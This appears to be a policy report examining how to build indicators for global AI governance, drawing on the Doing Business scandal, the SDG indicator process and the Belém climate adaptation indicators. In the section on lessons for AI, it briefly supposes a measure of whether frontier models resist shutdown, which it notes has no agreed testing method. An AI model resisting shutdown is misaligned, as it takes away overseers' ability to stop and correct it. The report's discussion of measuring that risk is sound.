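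For the time needed to start a business, the worst value was 100 days and the best was half a day. A country that cut the time from 20 days to 10 would raise its score on this indicator from 80.4 to 90.5. The indicator made up a quarter of the score for starting a business, which made up a tenth of the total, so the reform would add only about 0.25 points to the country's overall score. But many countries had nearly equal scores, so a fraction of a point could move a country several places.

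In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank suspended the index that August. A review it published in December found improper changes to four countries' data.

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021 that Chinese officials had complained in 2017 about their country's ranking, while the Bank's leaders were seeking more capital from member states, including China. A draft of the 2018 edition showed China falling from 78th to 85th. According to the firm, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, looked for changes in method that would help China, such as adding Hong Kong's data. The firm also found that Kristalina Georgieva, then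 the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers pressed staff to change particular data points. Staff made the changes, which added less than one point to China's score and kept the country in 78th place.

Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing. The Fund's board found in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role.

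WilmerHale found that staff had changed the Saudi data so that Saudi Arabia would top the list of most improved countries instead of Jordan. The change moved Saudi Arabia by only one place in the main ranking, but it determined which country got the headlines. The Bank discontinued the index on 16 September 2021, citing reviews and audits of the data and ethical concerns about the conduct of staff and former board officials.

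This is strong evidence that states care about rankings and that their displeasure can influence the people who compile them. In the Chinese case, officials only had to complain, and managers who wanted their support falsified the rank. The false rank stood for just over three years. A UN body that measured AI would have some of the same weaknesses, since the Panel relies on voluntary contributions and the UN Secretariat depends on large states for its budget. But the Panel's members don't work for the UN, and so far the Panel has not given countries an overall rank.

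Countries could also climb the ranking without any improper changes. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years, after its government made the index a priority. Some of its reforms were substantial, including a new bankruptcy law. But the Bank collected India's data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a faster permit office in Patna would not have improved the country's rank.

The World Bank kept measuring business rules after it ended Doing Business. The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 with scores on separate topics and no overall ranking. The scandal probably holds the same lesson for AI indicators. It is a good argument against combining them into a league table, especially one compiled by an organisation that needs the goodwill of the countries in it, but a weaker argument against publishing individual indicators, such as the share of people who are offline.

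### What could replace a common set

One alternative is a written assessment by experts, which is mostly what the Panel produces now. Experts can explain why they disagree and how sure they are, as participants at the February meeting of diplomats recommended. But governments can't easily tell from a written assessment whether things have improved since last year. Readers also pull numbers out of the text. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Panel's report for a policy forum and highlights the American and Chinese shares of computing power and the doubling time for AI agents' tasks. These figures are starting to function as indicators, although they aren't official ones.

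Governments could also measure AI nationally or in small groups. This fits Kratsios's view that governance must be local, and it suits measures that depend on local conditions, such as whether an AI tutor follows the national curriculum. It works badly for harm that crosses borders. Suppose one country counts an AI incident when the damage exceeds $1 million, and another when someone is injured. A cyberattack that costs each country $5 million and injures nobody would appear only in the first country's figures. Participants at the forum raised this problem, and California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident to avoid it. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a voluntary reporting framework for AI companies, and experts at the forum discussed efforts to expand use of the OECD's system for classifying incidents.

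A third possibility is to let several trackers compete. Climate scientists do this with global temperature, for which American, British, European and Japanese teams keep separate records. People trust the result more because the teams mostly agree, and where they differ, readers can see how uncertain it is. A government or company that wanted to distort the results would have to influence every team. This seems the most attractive alternative for AI, but it depends on the trackers having independent data. If five estimates of chatbot use all relied on the same company's press release, they would be little more informative than one.

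### The numbers that would remain

People who want an agreed set reply that without one, governments would be left with the indicators of whoever has the money and data to publish them. The Panel already depends on such sources for its figures on computing power and languages. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios presented his own small set of indicators, citing the market value of American AI companies, nearly $700 billion in planned spending on infrastructure, industry benchmarks that favoured American services, and the billion people who use American platforms. He did not say how many of those people were better off.

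China is building its own capacity to measure AI. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an international initiative to pool AI evaluations and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity in June. Neither group has published a set of indicators, but each could easily prefer measures on which its leading member does well. If Washington and Beijing agreed privately on what counts as a serious AI incident, other countries might end up using that definition without having had a say in it.

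The reply is right that some numbers will circulate whatever the UN does, but an agreed set might not change where they come from. If governments approved twenty indicators and paid for no new data, the Panel would have to fill most of them from the same private trackers and publish the figures under the UN's name. The United States could also discourage American companies from cooperating, even though the vote of 117 to 2 shows that it can't stop the General Assembly from acting. That could leave the frontier-risk indicators almost empty, though it would hardly affect a household survey in Ghana.

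## Can the choice be left to technical experts? Evidence from the SDG indicators

If governments did want an agreed set of indicators, diplomats might be glad to let experts choose them. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are the largest test of that idea so far. Diplomats negotiated the goals, and then a group of national statisticians, the Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), chose more than 200 indicators to measure progress towards them.

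People disagree about whether this division of labour keeps politics out of the choice. Some think it can if experts follow clear criteria. While diplomats were still drafting the goals, the New Economics Foundation's *Reducing economic inequality as a Sustainable Development Goal* (2014) recommended scoring every proposed goal, target and indicator so that politics would not take over the final decision. Others expect the politics to move into the technical stage, where fewer people notice it. *Sustainable Development Goal Indicators are technical, but also political* (Long, 2015) warned that a goal could differ in practice from the goal on paper if the indicators missed its purpose.

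Long, a political scientist who worked with a civil society campaign on the goals, also noticed that governments were selective about expertise. Many that accepted a technical process for the indicators refused to let experts check the targets. Governments that wanted fewer targets liked to quote a scientific review that had found only 29% of the targets well formulated.

### From 169 targets to 234 indicators

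The SDGs consist of 17 goals, such as ending hunger, and 169 targets, which are narrower promises under each goal. Diplomats drafted both in 2013 and 2014, and all UN members adopted them in September 2015. Statisticians sent the diplomats 29 briefing notes and answered their questions, but had no formal part in the decisions. The diplomats promised to reduce maternal deaths to fewer than 70 per 100,000 live births by 2030, but for tourism they promised policies to promote "sustainable tourism" and left others to work out what that meant. Only about 30% of the targets include a number, according to the IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026). Many of its 26 authors helped to build the indicator framework.

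Work on the indicators began before the targets were final. In December 2014 the diplomats who led the negotiations requested a first list by March, and international agencies proposed 304 measures. Statistical offices in 70 countries gave each measure three grades from A to C, for whether countries could produce the data, whether the measure was suitable, and how relevant it was to the target. A measure graded AAC would have been easy to produce and suitable, but of little relevance to its target.

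The UN Statistical Commission, where the world's chief statisticians meet, created the IAEG-SDGs in March 2015. Its members came from 27 national statistical offices, and only they could decide. The Commission wanted countries to lead because international agencies had largely chosen the 60 indicators for the previous set of goals, which many governments resented. UN agencies, campaigners, academics and companies attended as observers. In the early meetings, the campaigners, academics and companies had to make prepared joint statements at the end of each session, so they couldn't disagree with one another or respond to what they had just heard.

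The group first met in June 2015 and had about nine months to finish. Between August and December it received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. The members had hoped to find one indicator for each target, but had to give up because many targets covered several subjects.

In March 2016 the Commission accepted a first list of 230 indicators as a practical starting point. The General Assembly adopted a revised framework of 232 in July 2017 and scheduled two full reviews. The first, in 2020, left 231 indicators. For the second, in 2025, governments, agencies and campaigners sent in 68 proposals, and the IAEG-SDGs put 15 out for public consultation. Its *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024) recommended 11 changes, including three additions, which brought the total to 234.

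### How the tiers worked

In 2016 the IAEG-SDGs began sorting the indicators into three tiers. A tier I indicator has an internationally agreed method and regular data covering at least half the countries and half the population in every region where it is relevant. A tier II indicator has an agreed method, but countries don't produce the data regularly. A tier III indicator has no agreed method yet. A few indicators have parts in different tiers.

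| | Total | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | 230 | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 232 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 |
| December 2020 | 231 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 |
| November 2024 | 231 | 161 | 62 | 0 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 234 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 |

Indicators in tier III risked being removed, although the UN Statistics Division's *Tier classification* (2026) states that all indicators are equally important and that the tiers exist only to help plan the work. The UN agency responsible for each tier III indicator had to develop a method, consult governments and test the method in every region. Some countries refused to take part in the tests, sometimes because they had no money for them. In 2019 the IAEG-SDGs told the agencies that it would remove any indicator still without an agreed method by early 2020.

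Whether a measure survived therefore depended partly on who could pay for the work. By one estimate, producing the tier I and II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries would cost nearly $3 billion a year, about as much as the proposed Global Fund on AI would raise in total. Most of the extra funding that countries and agencies expected never came. The IAEG-SDGs admits that the cost estimates did not necessarily influence which indicators it chose.

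Tourism shows what could happen to a measure in tier III. The original indicator was the share of tourism jobs that were in sustainable tourism. The UN's tourism agency had worked on a definition of sustainable tourism for about 25 years without finishing it, and in 2020 the IAEG-SDGs deleted the indicator. It also rejected a simple count of tourism jobs as a substitute, because that would nearly duplicate an existing indicator of tourism's share of the economy. Caribbean governments, whose countries earn much of their income from visitors, threatened to withhold approval of the whole package but grudgingly gave way. Five years later the group added a count of tourism jobs. That count would include jobs at a resort that drained the local water supply, so neither indicator for the sustainable tourism target measures sustainability.

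The rules for the 2025 review made it even harder to add anything new. The IAEG-SDGs refused to consider proposals without an agreed method and required data covering at least 40% of countries and of the population in the relevant regions. There was a good reason for these rules, which protected overworked statistical offices, but they also excluded measures of any problem that few countries had counted, however serious the problem was.

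### Income inequality

In target 10.1, governments promised that by 2030 "income growth of the bottom 40 per cent" would outpace the national average. The indicator compares growth in income or spending per person among the poorest 40% with growth in the whole population. OpenGlobalRights' *Tackling inequality* attributes this approach to the World Bank, which was promoting "shared prosperity".

*A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future* recounts that economic justice groups and some national delegations wanted measures that included the rich. One was the Palma ratio, the total income of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%. Another was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all of it.

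The choice matters because a country can meet the target while the gap between its richest people and everyone else widens. Suppose a country has 100 people in three groups, and everyone within a group earns the same.

| | People | Income each, before | Income each, after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40% | 40 | $4,000 | $4,800 | 20% |
| Middle 50% | 50 | $10,000 | $10,400 | 4% |
| Richest 10% | 10 | $34,000 | $44,200 | 30% |
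| Everyone | 100 | $10,000 | $11,540 | 15.4% |

The incomes of the poorest 40% grow by 20%, above the average of 15.4%, so the country meets the target. But the income gap between a rich person and a poor one widens from $30,000 to $39,400. The Palma ratio rises from 2.13 to 2.30, and the Gini coefficient from 0.36 to 0.38. The country can meet the target while both inequality measures rise because the middle group's incomes grow more slowly than those of the other two groups.

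The New Economics Foundation supported the Palma ratio but pointed out that it, too, misses changes in the middle of the income distribution. If the middle group's income had instead halved to $5,000, the Palma ratio would still be 2.30. The country would also beat the target by a wider margin, because the national average would have dropped.

In *Keeping Out Extreme Inequality from the SDG Agenda*, the development economist Fukuda-Parr (2019) describes an intense dispute during the negotiations over whether inequality was about including poor and marginalised people or about extreme differences in income and wealth. The first view won, and a civil society report, 2030 Spotlight, blames resistance from some powerful governments. The Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, wanted a broader measure that compared the Palma ratio before taxes with the ratio after taxes and benefits.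 According to Global Policy Forum, a similar indicator appeared in earlier proposals by the statisticians in the IAEG-SDGs and then disappeared.

Oxfam tried again in 2024 with proposals to add both the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio. The Gini was rejected, according to the UN Statistics Division's *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals*, because another indicator already used it and target 10.1 was specifically about the poorest 40%. The Palma ratio went to public consultation but was not among the 11 recommended changes, and the IAEG-SDGs didn't explain why in its report to the Commission. One of the 15 proposals had been withdrawn at its submitter's request, but the group did not say which.

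Much of the politics around measuring inequality came before the technical stage, although critics often use inequality as their main example of politics within that stage. Once diplomats had written a target about the poorest 40%, statisticians could honestly say that a measure of the richest 10% didn't fit it. The campaigners also got part of what they wanted, because the framework now has an indicator of how much taxes and benefits reduce the Gini coefficient. The Center for Economic and Social Rights had proposed a similar indicator with a different measure of inequality.

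### Access to justice

In Target 16.3, governments promised to "promote the rule of law at the national and international levels" and to "ensure equal access to justice for all". The statisticians' draft indicators covered only criminal justice, measuring how many victims of crime reported it and how long people stayed in detention before trial. A family whose land the government had seized would not have appeared in either figure.

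*Access to justice for all*, by Vivek Maru and Stacey Cram, is a critical account of the meeting in Bangkok in October 2015 where the group discussed the draft. Maru and Cram, who work for Namati, an organisation that supports grassroots legal advocates, thought the experts had rushed the discussion and focused on what government agencies already counted. The British representative doubted that countries could measure citizens' perceptions of justice, and others soon agreed. Maru and Cram found this odd, since British researchers had surveyed people about their legal problems since 1996 and the World Justice Project was collecting similar data in more than 100 countries.

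They supported two other measures. One was the share of people facing an injustice who had tried to resolve it through an institution and felt the outcome was just. The other was the share of people who could get independent legal help that they found useful. Maru and Cram were campaigning for these measures, so their account of the meeting is hardly neutral. But the draft was narrower than the target, and this time the statisticians could not say that the diplomats' wording had forced their choice.

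The framework kept its focus on criminal justice until March 2020, when the Commission added an indicator on civil justice. PRIO's *The SDGs, access to civil justice, and legal technology* describes the addition as the result of a long and complex process. The new indicator measures the share of people with a dispute in the past two years who reached a formal or informal way of resolving it. If 1,000 people had disputes, 600 of them reached a court, mediator or village council, and 250 thought the outcome was just, the new indicator would be 60%, while Namati's first measure would be 25%. The addition was an improvement, but a country could still score well if its courts were open to everyone but treated most people unfairly.

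Experts had struggled from the start to agree on targets and indicators for justice and security. *‘There Was A Third Man . . . ’* (Desai and Schomerus, 2017) describes a two-day meeting in Vienna in 2013, where a UN agency brought together about 20 specialists to develop them. The specialists considered dozens of possibilities, from the number of police per 100,000 people to the number of human rights treaties a country had ratified, and agreed on none. The final document was a revised version of the invitation. A few months later, another UN agency invited several of the same people to New York to discuss the subject again.

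Desai and Schomerus, who both attended the meeting, concluded that participants were mainly positioning themselves for future work and funding, such as research budgets or money to build up statistical offices. Both are sceptical academics, and they relied on their notes and memories of one meeting among many. Still, their account is a reminder that experts have interests of their own, and that technical skill doesn't help much when nobody has settled what "justice" should include.

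### Sustainable agriculture

In target 2.4, governments promised to "ensure sustainable food production systems and implement resilient agricultural practices" that raise output, protect ecosystems, help farmers adapt to climate change and improve the soil. The indicator is the share of farmland under productive and sustainable agriculture, so someone had to decide when a farm counts as both.

The rival measures of sustainable agriculture came from different ideas of good farming. Broadly, farm ministries and agribusiness tend to care most about output and income per hectare. Environmental groups put more weight on soil, water, pesticides and wildlife, and organisations of farm workers and smallholders on wages and land rights. A national statistician who worked on the SDG indicators recalled that an official in her country's government was upset about the numbers she had used for sustainable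 agriculture. She could think of ten other ways to measure it, but he didn't want any of them and eventually suggested that perhaps there should be no number.

The result was a compromise that combined nine sub-indicators, according to the University of Oslo. This avoided a choice between the different ideas of good farming, but required a choice about how to combine the results. If 90% of a country's farmland passes on income, 70% on soil and 40% on wages, the country scores 67% when the results are averaged and 40% when only the lowest counts. Both rules are defensible, but the second gives a government that neglects farm workers a much worse score. Few ministers would recognise the choice of rule as political if it appeared in the notes on method.

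Measuring so many things is also expensive. The IAEG-SDGs found that many indicators that had numerous parts or needed new surveys still have data gaps or rely on proxies. Sustainable agriculture would have been hard to measure even without the politics, which made it harder.

### What researchers and insiders found

These disputes were among the subjects of a 2019 special issue of the journal *Global Policy*. Its contributors used case studies, which also covered education and the environment, to reconstruct how negotiators and experts had set and measured the goals. Summarising the findings in *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs*, Fukuda-Parr and McNeill (2019) reported that open negotiations had produced more ambitious goals than before, but that the targets and indicators chosen for many of them were less ambitious. Sometimes a good indicator was hard to define.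 In other cases people used indicators to "reorient or pervert the meaning of the goal", and the dispute was hidden because the process looked technical.

The education indicators show how much a proxy can leave out. The University of Oslo points out that the framework measures skills for work by computer skills, and disabled people's access to school by basic infrastructure such as electricity, toilets and internet connections. A school could have all three and still have no way for a pupil in a wheelchair to get upstairs.

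Case studies are good for finding out how a particular decision was made, but less useful for judging how often politics changed an indicator, because the researchers looked at contested subjects. Nobody seems to have studied a random sample of the 230 or so indicators, many of which, like the maternal death rate, caused far less argument.

In the same issue, Serge Kapto's three-page commentary, *Layers of Politics and Power Struggles in the SDG Indicators Process* (2019), argued that the politics of the negotiations had inevitably affected the technical work, and described tensions between competing priorities and groups. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2019) lists Kapto as working for the UN Development Programme, and the commentary offers an insider's perspective rather than a systematic study.

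Iversen (2023), in *Boundary experts*, studied empirically how the statisticians managed the boundary between science and politics. They worked for their national governments but had to follow scientific norms in a global group. They accepted some political behaviour as normal, such as arguing that an indicator was not relevant to their country, but considered open interference by a government unacceptable. Iversen thinks the tension between science and politics has no solution, and would rather give campaigners and international organisations a place in such groups so that the disagreements come into the open.

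The most convincing evidence comes from the IAEG-SDGs' 2026 review, in which the group acknowledged that governments had instructed some members to oppose politically sensitive indicators, and that UN agencies had persuaded ministries to support indicators whose methods the group doubted. The pressure to approve or remove particular indicators was strongest in the early years. People who built the framework have little reason to invent such a story. But they didn't report how many members had received instructions, which indicators were involved, or whether any failed as a result.

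### What the experts did well

Technical rules also helped the statisticians resist political pressure. For the 2025 review, Russia's statistical office proposed replacing the share of people who say they have experienced discrimination with the share of countries with an average income below $5,000. It called the existing indicator subjective. With the replacement, no government would have had to ask its citizens about discrimination. The IAEG-SDGs refused because the new measure didn't match the target and because an average doesn't show how income is distributed.

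The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which represents large alcohol producers, wanted to add to the only indicator on harmful drinking, which measures how much alcohol people consume. It argued that consumption alone did not capture patterns of drinking or the harm they cause. The point is reasonable, but these companies would rather governments did not focus on total sales. The proposal went to consultation but was not among the final changes. Singapore sent at least 11 nearly identical proposals asking the UN to clarify that indicators of foreign aid apply only to countries eligible for aid. The group treated this as a question of wording and left it to another process.

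The experts also made difficult subjects measurable. Agencies and countries developed methods for most of the tier III indicators within about four years. Campaigners helped to get deaths in armed conflict into the framework, and the SDGs made it politically safer for statistical offices to collect data on corruption and bribery. A powerful institution's favourite measure doesn't always win. According to *Statistical entrepreneurs* (2022), which draws on interviews with people in international organisations, advocates of measuring poverty by several kinds of hardship gained influence in a field that the World Bank's dollar-a-day line had dominated.

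These successes are incomplete. For several goals, including gender equality, climate and justice, trend data since 2015 still cover less than 30% of what the indicators require. Political support can also disappear. In 2020 the American representative at the Statistical Commission praised the review as inclusive and urged other countries to accept its standards, but the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026) reports that the United States has since begun actively opposing the goals.

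### What carries over to AI

Governments had already agreed on the SDG targets when statisticians chose the indicators, an advantage that designers of AI indicators would lack. When Oxfam proposed the Gini coefficient, the statisticians could check it against the text of the targets. If someone proposed measuring who owns the world's AI chips, experts would have no agreed target for judging whether ownership mattered. They would have to decide that themselves, along with the unit and the data source. Experts are therefore less likely to be able to keep politics out of AI indicators than out of SDG indicators.

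Technical experts might try to avoid the choice by picking whatever they could measure. Suppose a UN group applied the rules of the 2025 SDG review to AI. The share of people online would qualify easily. Weekly use of AI might qualify once enough statistical offices had added the same question to their household surveys. A measure of whether frontier models resist shutdown would fail, because testers have no agreed method. Ownership of chips would probably fail too, since the figures come from private estimates with wide margins of error. The group's list would consist mostly of access indicators. Many governments might be pleased with that, but nobody would have had to argue that access matters more than loss of control or dependence on foreign suppliers.

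The tiers show that an assessment can include an important measure before its method is ready, provided that someone has the money and the responsibility to develop it. But the SDG timetable would be too slow for AI. At the pace the Panel cites, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double 7 to 12 times in the four years it took to empty tier III. By then, every leading model might pass an agreed test. AI testers would have to keep revising their methods and find some way to compare old results with new ones, whereas statisticians can measure maternal deaths in much the same way for decades.

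The IAEG-SDGs' members worked for governments, whereas the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions. That should reduce the most direct kind of interference. But national statisticians could start collecting the data in their own countries. The Panel's members can't order a survey in Ghana or a test at OpenAI, so they would depend more on what others chose to give them. They come from a wider range of fields than the statisticians did, which goes some way towards the mixed group that Iversen recommends, though they don't represent campaigners or international organisations.

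The IAEG-SDGs recommends involving statisticians while diplomats are still drafting. For AI, the consultations before the 2027 Dialogue would be a good time to start. For example, if governments wanted an understanding on "fair access to computing power", experts could ask whether they meant chips on a country's soil, chips its companies own, or computing time its researchers can afford. Governments would then have to make that political choice in public, and the experts could measure what they chose.

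Experts could also publish the measures they reject, with their reasons. The UN did this for proposals it turned down before the public consultation in 2024, so the case against the Gini coefficient is public, though the case against the Palma ratio is not. The Panel could do the same in a few pages a year. Campaigners who learned that a measure was rejected for lack of data could then try to raise money for a survey.

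## Should the assessment measure what richer countries provide? Evidence from climate adaptation

If an assessment reports that only 5% of the officials in a poor country's health ministry know how to check an AI system before the ministry buys it, most readers will probably conclude that the ministry should train its staff. If the assessment instead reports that richer countries promised to train 1,000 officials there and trained 40, readers will want to know why the other 960 weren't trained. Both figures can be accurate, but the first makes the poor country look responsible for the gap, while the second makes richer countries look responsible.

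Governments have already had this argument about climate adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a warmer climate. In the Paris Agreement, they set a Global Goal on Adaptation to strengthen countries' ability to cope and make them less vulnerable. Unlike the temperature goal, it has no number, so negotiators had to decide how to measure progress, much as the designers of a global AI assessment must. One of their main disputes was about "means of implementation", the UN's term for the finance, technology and capacity-building that help countries meet a goal.

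### From thousands of candidates to 59

In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed on 11 targets under the adaptation goal. Seven cover subjects such as water, food and health, and four cover the steps of adaptation, from assessing risks to monitoring results. Governments gave themselves two years to choose indicators, and the chairs of the talks brought in 78 experts to help.

Sources differ on how many candidate indicators there were at first. *Considerations for Selecting Indicators for the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience*, from the American climate think tank C2ES, gives 5,304 as of September 2024, many of them overlapping. *From aspiration to application* (2026), from the London research institute IIED, gives about 10,000. The later counts are more certain. The experts had 490 candidates in May 2025, about 113 in August and 100 in September, the most governments would allow.

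At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments adopted 59 adaptation indicators. The official text, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2026), lists 38 under the seven subjects and 21 under the four steps.

The experts' shortlist was not ready to use. According to UNFCCC's *Workshop under the United Arab Emirates–Belém work programme* (2025), the experts told a workshop in October 2025 that only 22 of the 100 indicators had complete metadata, the definitions and instructions countries need to calculate an indicator in the same way. About half needed more work on their metadata, and the rest had little or none. Most would probably have failed the test for new SDG indicators.

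### Whose money to count

At first, governments disagreed about whether to measure means of implementation. In Baku in 2024 they agreed, as a compromise, to use indicators of "enabling factors", a vaguer term that included means of implementation (C2ES 2025).

The argument resumed in Bonn in June 2025. Developing countries wanted to track whether developed countries were meeting their responsibilities to provide support. Developed countries wanted a broader definition of adaptation finance, which could have included what developing countries spent from their own budgets, according to an observer quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Countries reach hard-fought compromise on climate adaptation metrics in Bonn*. After more than six hours of deadlock, the countries told the experts to include adaptation finance but did not specify who should provide or receive it.

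The definition makes a large difference. Suppose a poor country needs $500 million a year for adaptation. Foreign governments give it $50 million, its own government spends $150 million, and private companies invest $100 million. By the broad definition, the country has $300 million, or 60% of what it needs. If only foreign public money counts, it has 10% of what it needs. If the foreign governments halved their aid and the country replaced the money by closing schools, the broad figure would still be 60%.

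The experts left the choice to governments by offering four versions of the main finance indicator. In its *Preliminary Assessment of the final list of potential GGA indicators* (2025), Climate Action Network, which links more than 2,000 campaign groups, favoured the two versions that counted only international public finance from developed countries. One covered money "provided" and the other money "provided or mobilised". "Mobilised" usually refers to money that public funds have attracted from elsewhere. If a $20 million grant leads a bank to invest $80 million, the donor could claim $20 million as provided and another $80 million as mobilised. The network wanted governments to define the terms before using them.

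Climate Action Network also objected to counting private finance, because companies have no obligations under the climate agreements, and to monitoring national spending, which it considered a problem for sovereignty. In Belém the African and Arab groups asked to postpone the indicators for two years, according to a news report that Little Bunker (2025) reposted. They argued that counting domestic budgets as adaptation finance could shift the financial responsibility onto developing countries. Developing countries were divided, though, and Latin American governments wanted to adopt the indicators immediately.

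Rich countries were protective of their own budgets too. In separate talks in Belém about how they should report future climate finance, the EU, Canada and Norway warned against wording about their internal budget processes because they thought the wording infringed on national sovereignty. This account comes from the *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that records UN environmental talks.

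Countries also bargained over adaptation finance at COP30. Developing countries wanted a promise to triple it, which developed countries opposed, according to *COP30 marks milestone on adaptation agenda* (Mustaqeem, 2025), written for Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Near the end, the EU indicated that it could move "beyond their comfort zone" on adaptation finance if the conference did more to cut emissions.

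### The last two days in Belém

A few days before the conference ended, the negotiators' draft was still full of brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. The Brazilian presidency then wrote its own text. UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2025), the version dated 3 a.m. on 21 November, contains the 59 indicators in almost their final form but only a placeholder for the new finance goal. Grupo Sur, a South American negotiating group, rejected the presidency's text that day, complaining that the new indicators did not come from the experts' list and that governments had not helped to write them.

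On 22 November the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, brought down his gavel to adopt the decision. Panama protested that the text had come very late and erased two years of expert work. It also rejected a paragraph stating that the indicators created no new financial obligations. Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay and Ecuador supported Panama.

Other objections had less to do with money. The EU said it could not accept the decision because the indicators did not fit the Paris Agreement or the mandate for the work. Switzerland complained that someone had modified the experts' indicators instead of selecting from them. Canada expected reporting to become more complex and less comprehensive. Sierra Leone called the indicators unclear, unmeasurable and in many cases unusable. But the African Group and the least developed countries, which both include Sierra Leone, supported the way forward,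 as did Brazil, South Africa, India and China.

Accounts differ on whether delegations objected before or after the gavel fell. Mustaqeem writes that they objected afterwards. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the objecting delegations told the plenary they had raised their flags before it fell. Both accounts could be right, since Corrêa do Lago said he had not been aware of the flags. He suspended the meeting for more than an hour, then confirmed that the decision stood and that governments could continue work on the indicators in June.

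Governments also attached a long list of disclaimers. The indicators are voluntary and non-punitive, nobody should use them to compare countries, and they create no new financial obligations. The draft of 21 November also ruled out "liability and compensation". The final text changed this to "liability or compensation", which seems slightly broader. Another disclaimer bars anyone from making the indicators a condition for developing countries to get climate funds. This was an important protection for governments that feared losing money if they scored badly.

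One of these disclaimers undermines the indicators. Governments declared that the indicators would not establish standard global methods or ways of collecting data. Two countries could therefore report different things under the same indicator, although nobody is supposed to compare their results. In the same decision, governments asked for technical work to improve the methods, which may gradually make reporting somewhat more consistent.

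The final text also filled the gap for the finance goal with a call for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the least developed countries had wanted this by 2030. Mohamed Adow, a Kenyan climate campaigner, complained that the promise had no clear base year. Tripling from a base of $20 billion, for example, would mean $60 billion, while tripling from $40 billion would mean $120 billion. Without a clear base year, even a perfect indicator of finance received could not show whether governments had kept the promise.

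### What happened to the wording

Comparing the experts' indicators with the adopted ones supports some of the complaints. The table gives four examples in shortened form.

| Subject | Experts' version | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Change in the death rate associated with heat | Death rate associated with climate impacts, compared with what it would otherwise have been |
| Advice to farmers | Number of institutional frameworks for research and advice | How far countries have implemented such frameworks, relative to needs |
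| Water and sanitation | Share of countries taking measures to extend services to vulnerable groups | Extent of the measures, relative to needs |
| Health workers | Share of the health ministry's workforce with training on climate and health | Share of health practitioners who have received capacity-building support on adaptation and health |

The adopted indicator of deaths is better in principle, because it measures what adaptation achieved, but it is much harder to calculate. A country whose heat deaths fell from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people could report a 20% drop under the experts' version. The adopted indicator would also require it to estimate deaths from floods, storms and other hazards, and how many people would otherwise have died.

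The indicator on advice to farmers also improved in one way and got worse in another. Climate Action Network had complained that the experts' version counted institutional frameworks whether or not they worked. The adopted version covers whether countries have put them into practice, but it has no obvious unit, and someone must decide what a country needs. The indicator was changed even though no government had commented on it at the October workshop.

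The indicator for health workers changed from measuring "training", which a ministry could provide for its own staff, to measuring "capacity-building support", which suggests outside help. A ministry that trained every doctor from its own budget might score 100% on the experts' version and, on a strict reading, zero on the adopted one.

Grupo Sur overstated its case, however, because the presidency did not replace everything. The indicator for the share of farmland managed with practices relevant to adaptation differs from the experts' version only in the spelling of one word.

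The adopted finance indicator gave both sides something. It includes the international public finance that developed countries provide and developing countries receive, in nearly the same words as one of Climate Action Network's preferred options. Campaigners could quote that figure, but a donor government could quote the larger total that contains it, which countries report under the Paris Agreement's existing rules and which also includes money that donors mobilise. Separate indicators cover technology and capacity-building.

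Governments dropped the measures of poor countries' own spending. Lakin (2026), in *An indication of opacity*, a paper for a Kenyan public finance institute, counted 7 indicators of domestic public finance among the 41 that were dropped. The 7 included the share of the government's budget for adaptation and the amount it spent each year. Lakin concluded that governments would accept a measure of what the international community gives, but not of how countries use that money and their own.

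Adow was glad that some indicators were dropped, because he thought they would have penalised poorer countries "simply for being poor", Mail & Guardian reported. That criticism fits some measures better than others. A government that can spend only $100 per person in total will always score badly on the amount it spends on adaptation, but it could score well on the share of its budget. Lakin is concerned for the citizens of these countries, who need to know what their governments do with the money. Research in Kenya in 2024 found that the country's adaptation plans were hard to trace in its budget and seemed badly underfunded. Lakin accepts that rich countries should pay more, but wants the contributions of both rich and poorer countries measured.

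### A list without a method

In the Belém decision, governments gave themselves two more years to work out how to use the indicators they had adopted. Testing them is voluntary, while technical work on definitions and methods continues until November 2027. C2ES's *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026) found the link between the indicators and the promise to triple finance unclear. IIED suggested that governments try a small subset first, with technical help and money from climate funds, so that the indicators would not just add to their reporting.

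Basic questions were still open in June 2026. C2ES's *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026) asked what "testing" an indicator would involve and what governments meant by the "policy alignment" that the two-year process was supposed to produce. Governments will not review the list until 2029, after the next global stocktake of climate action and six years after they started looking for indicators.

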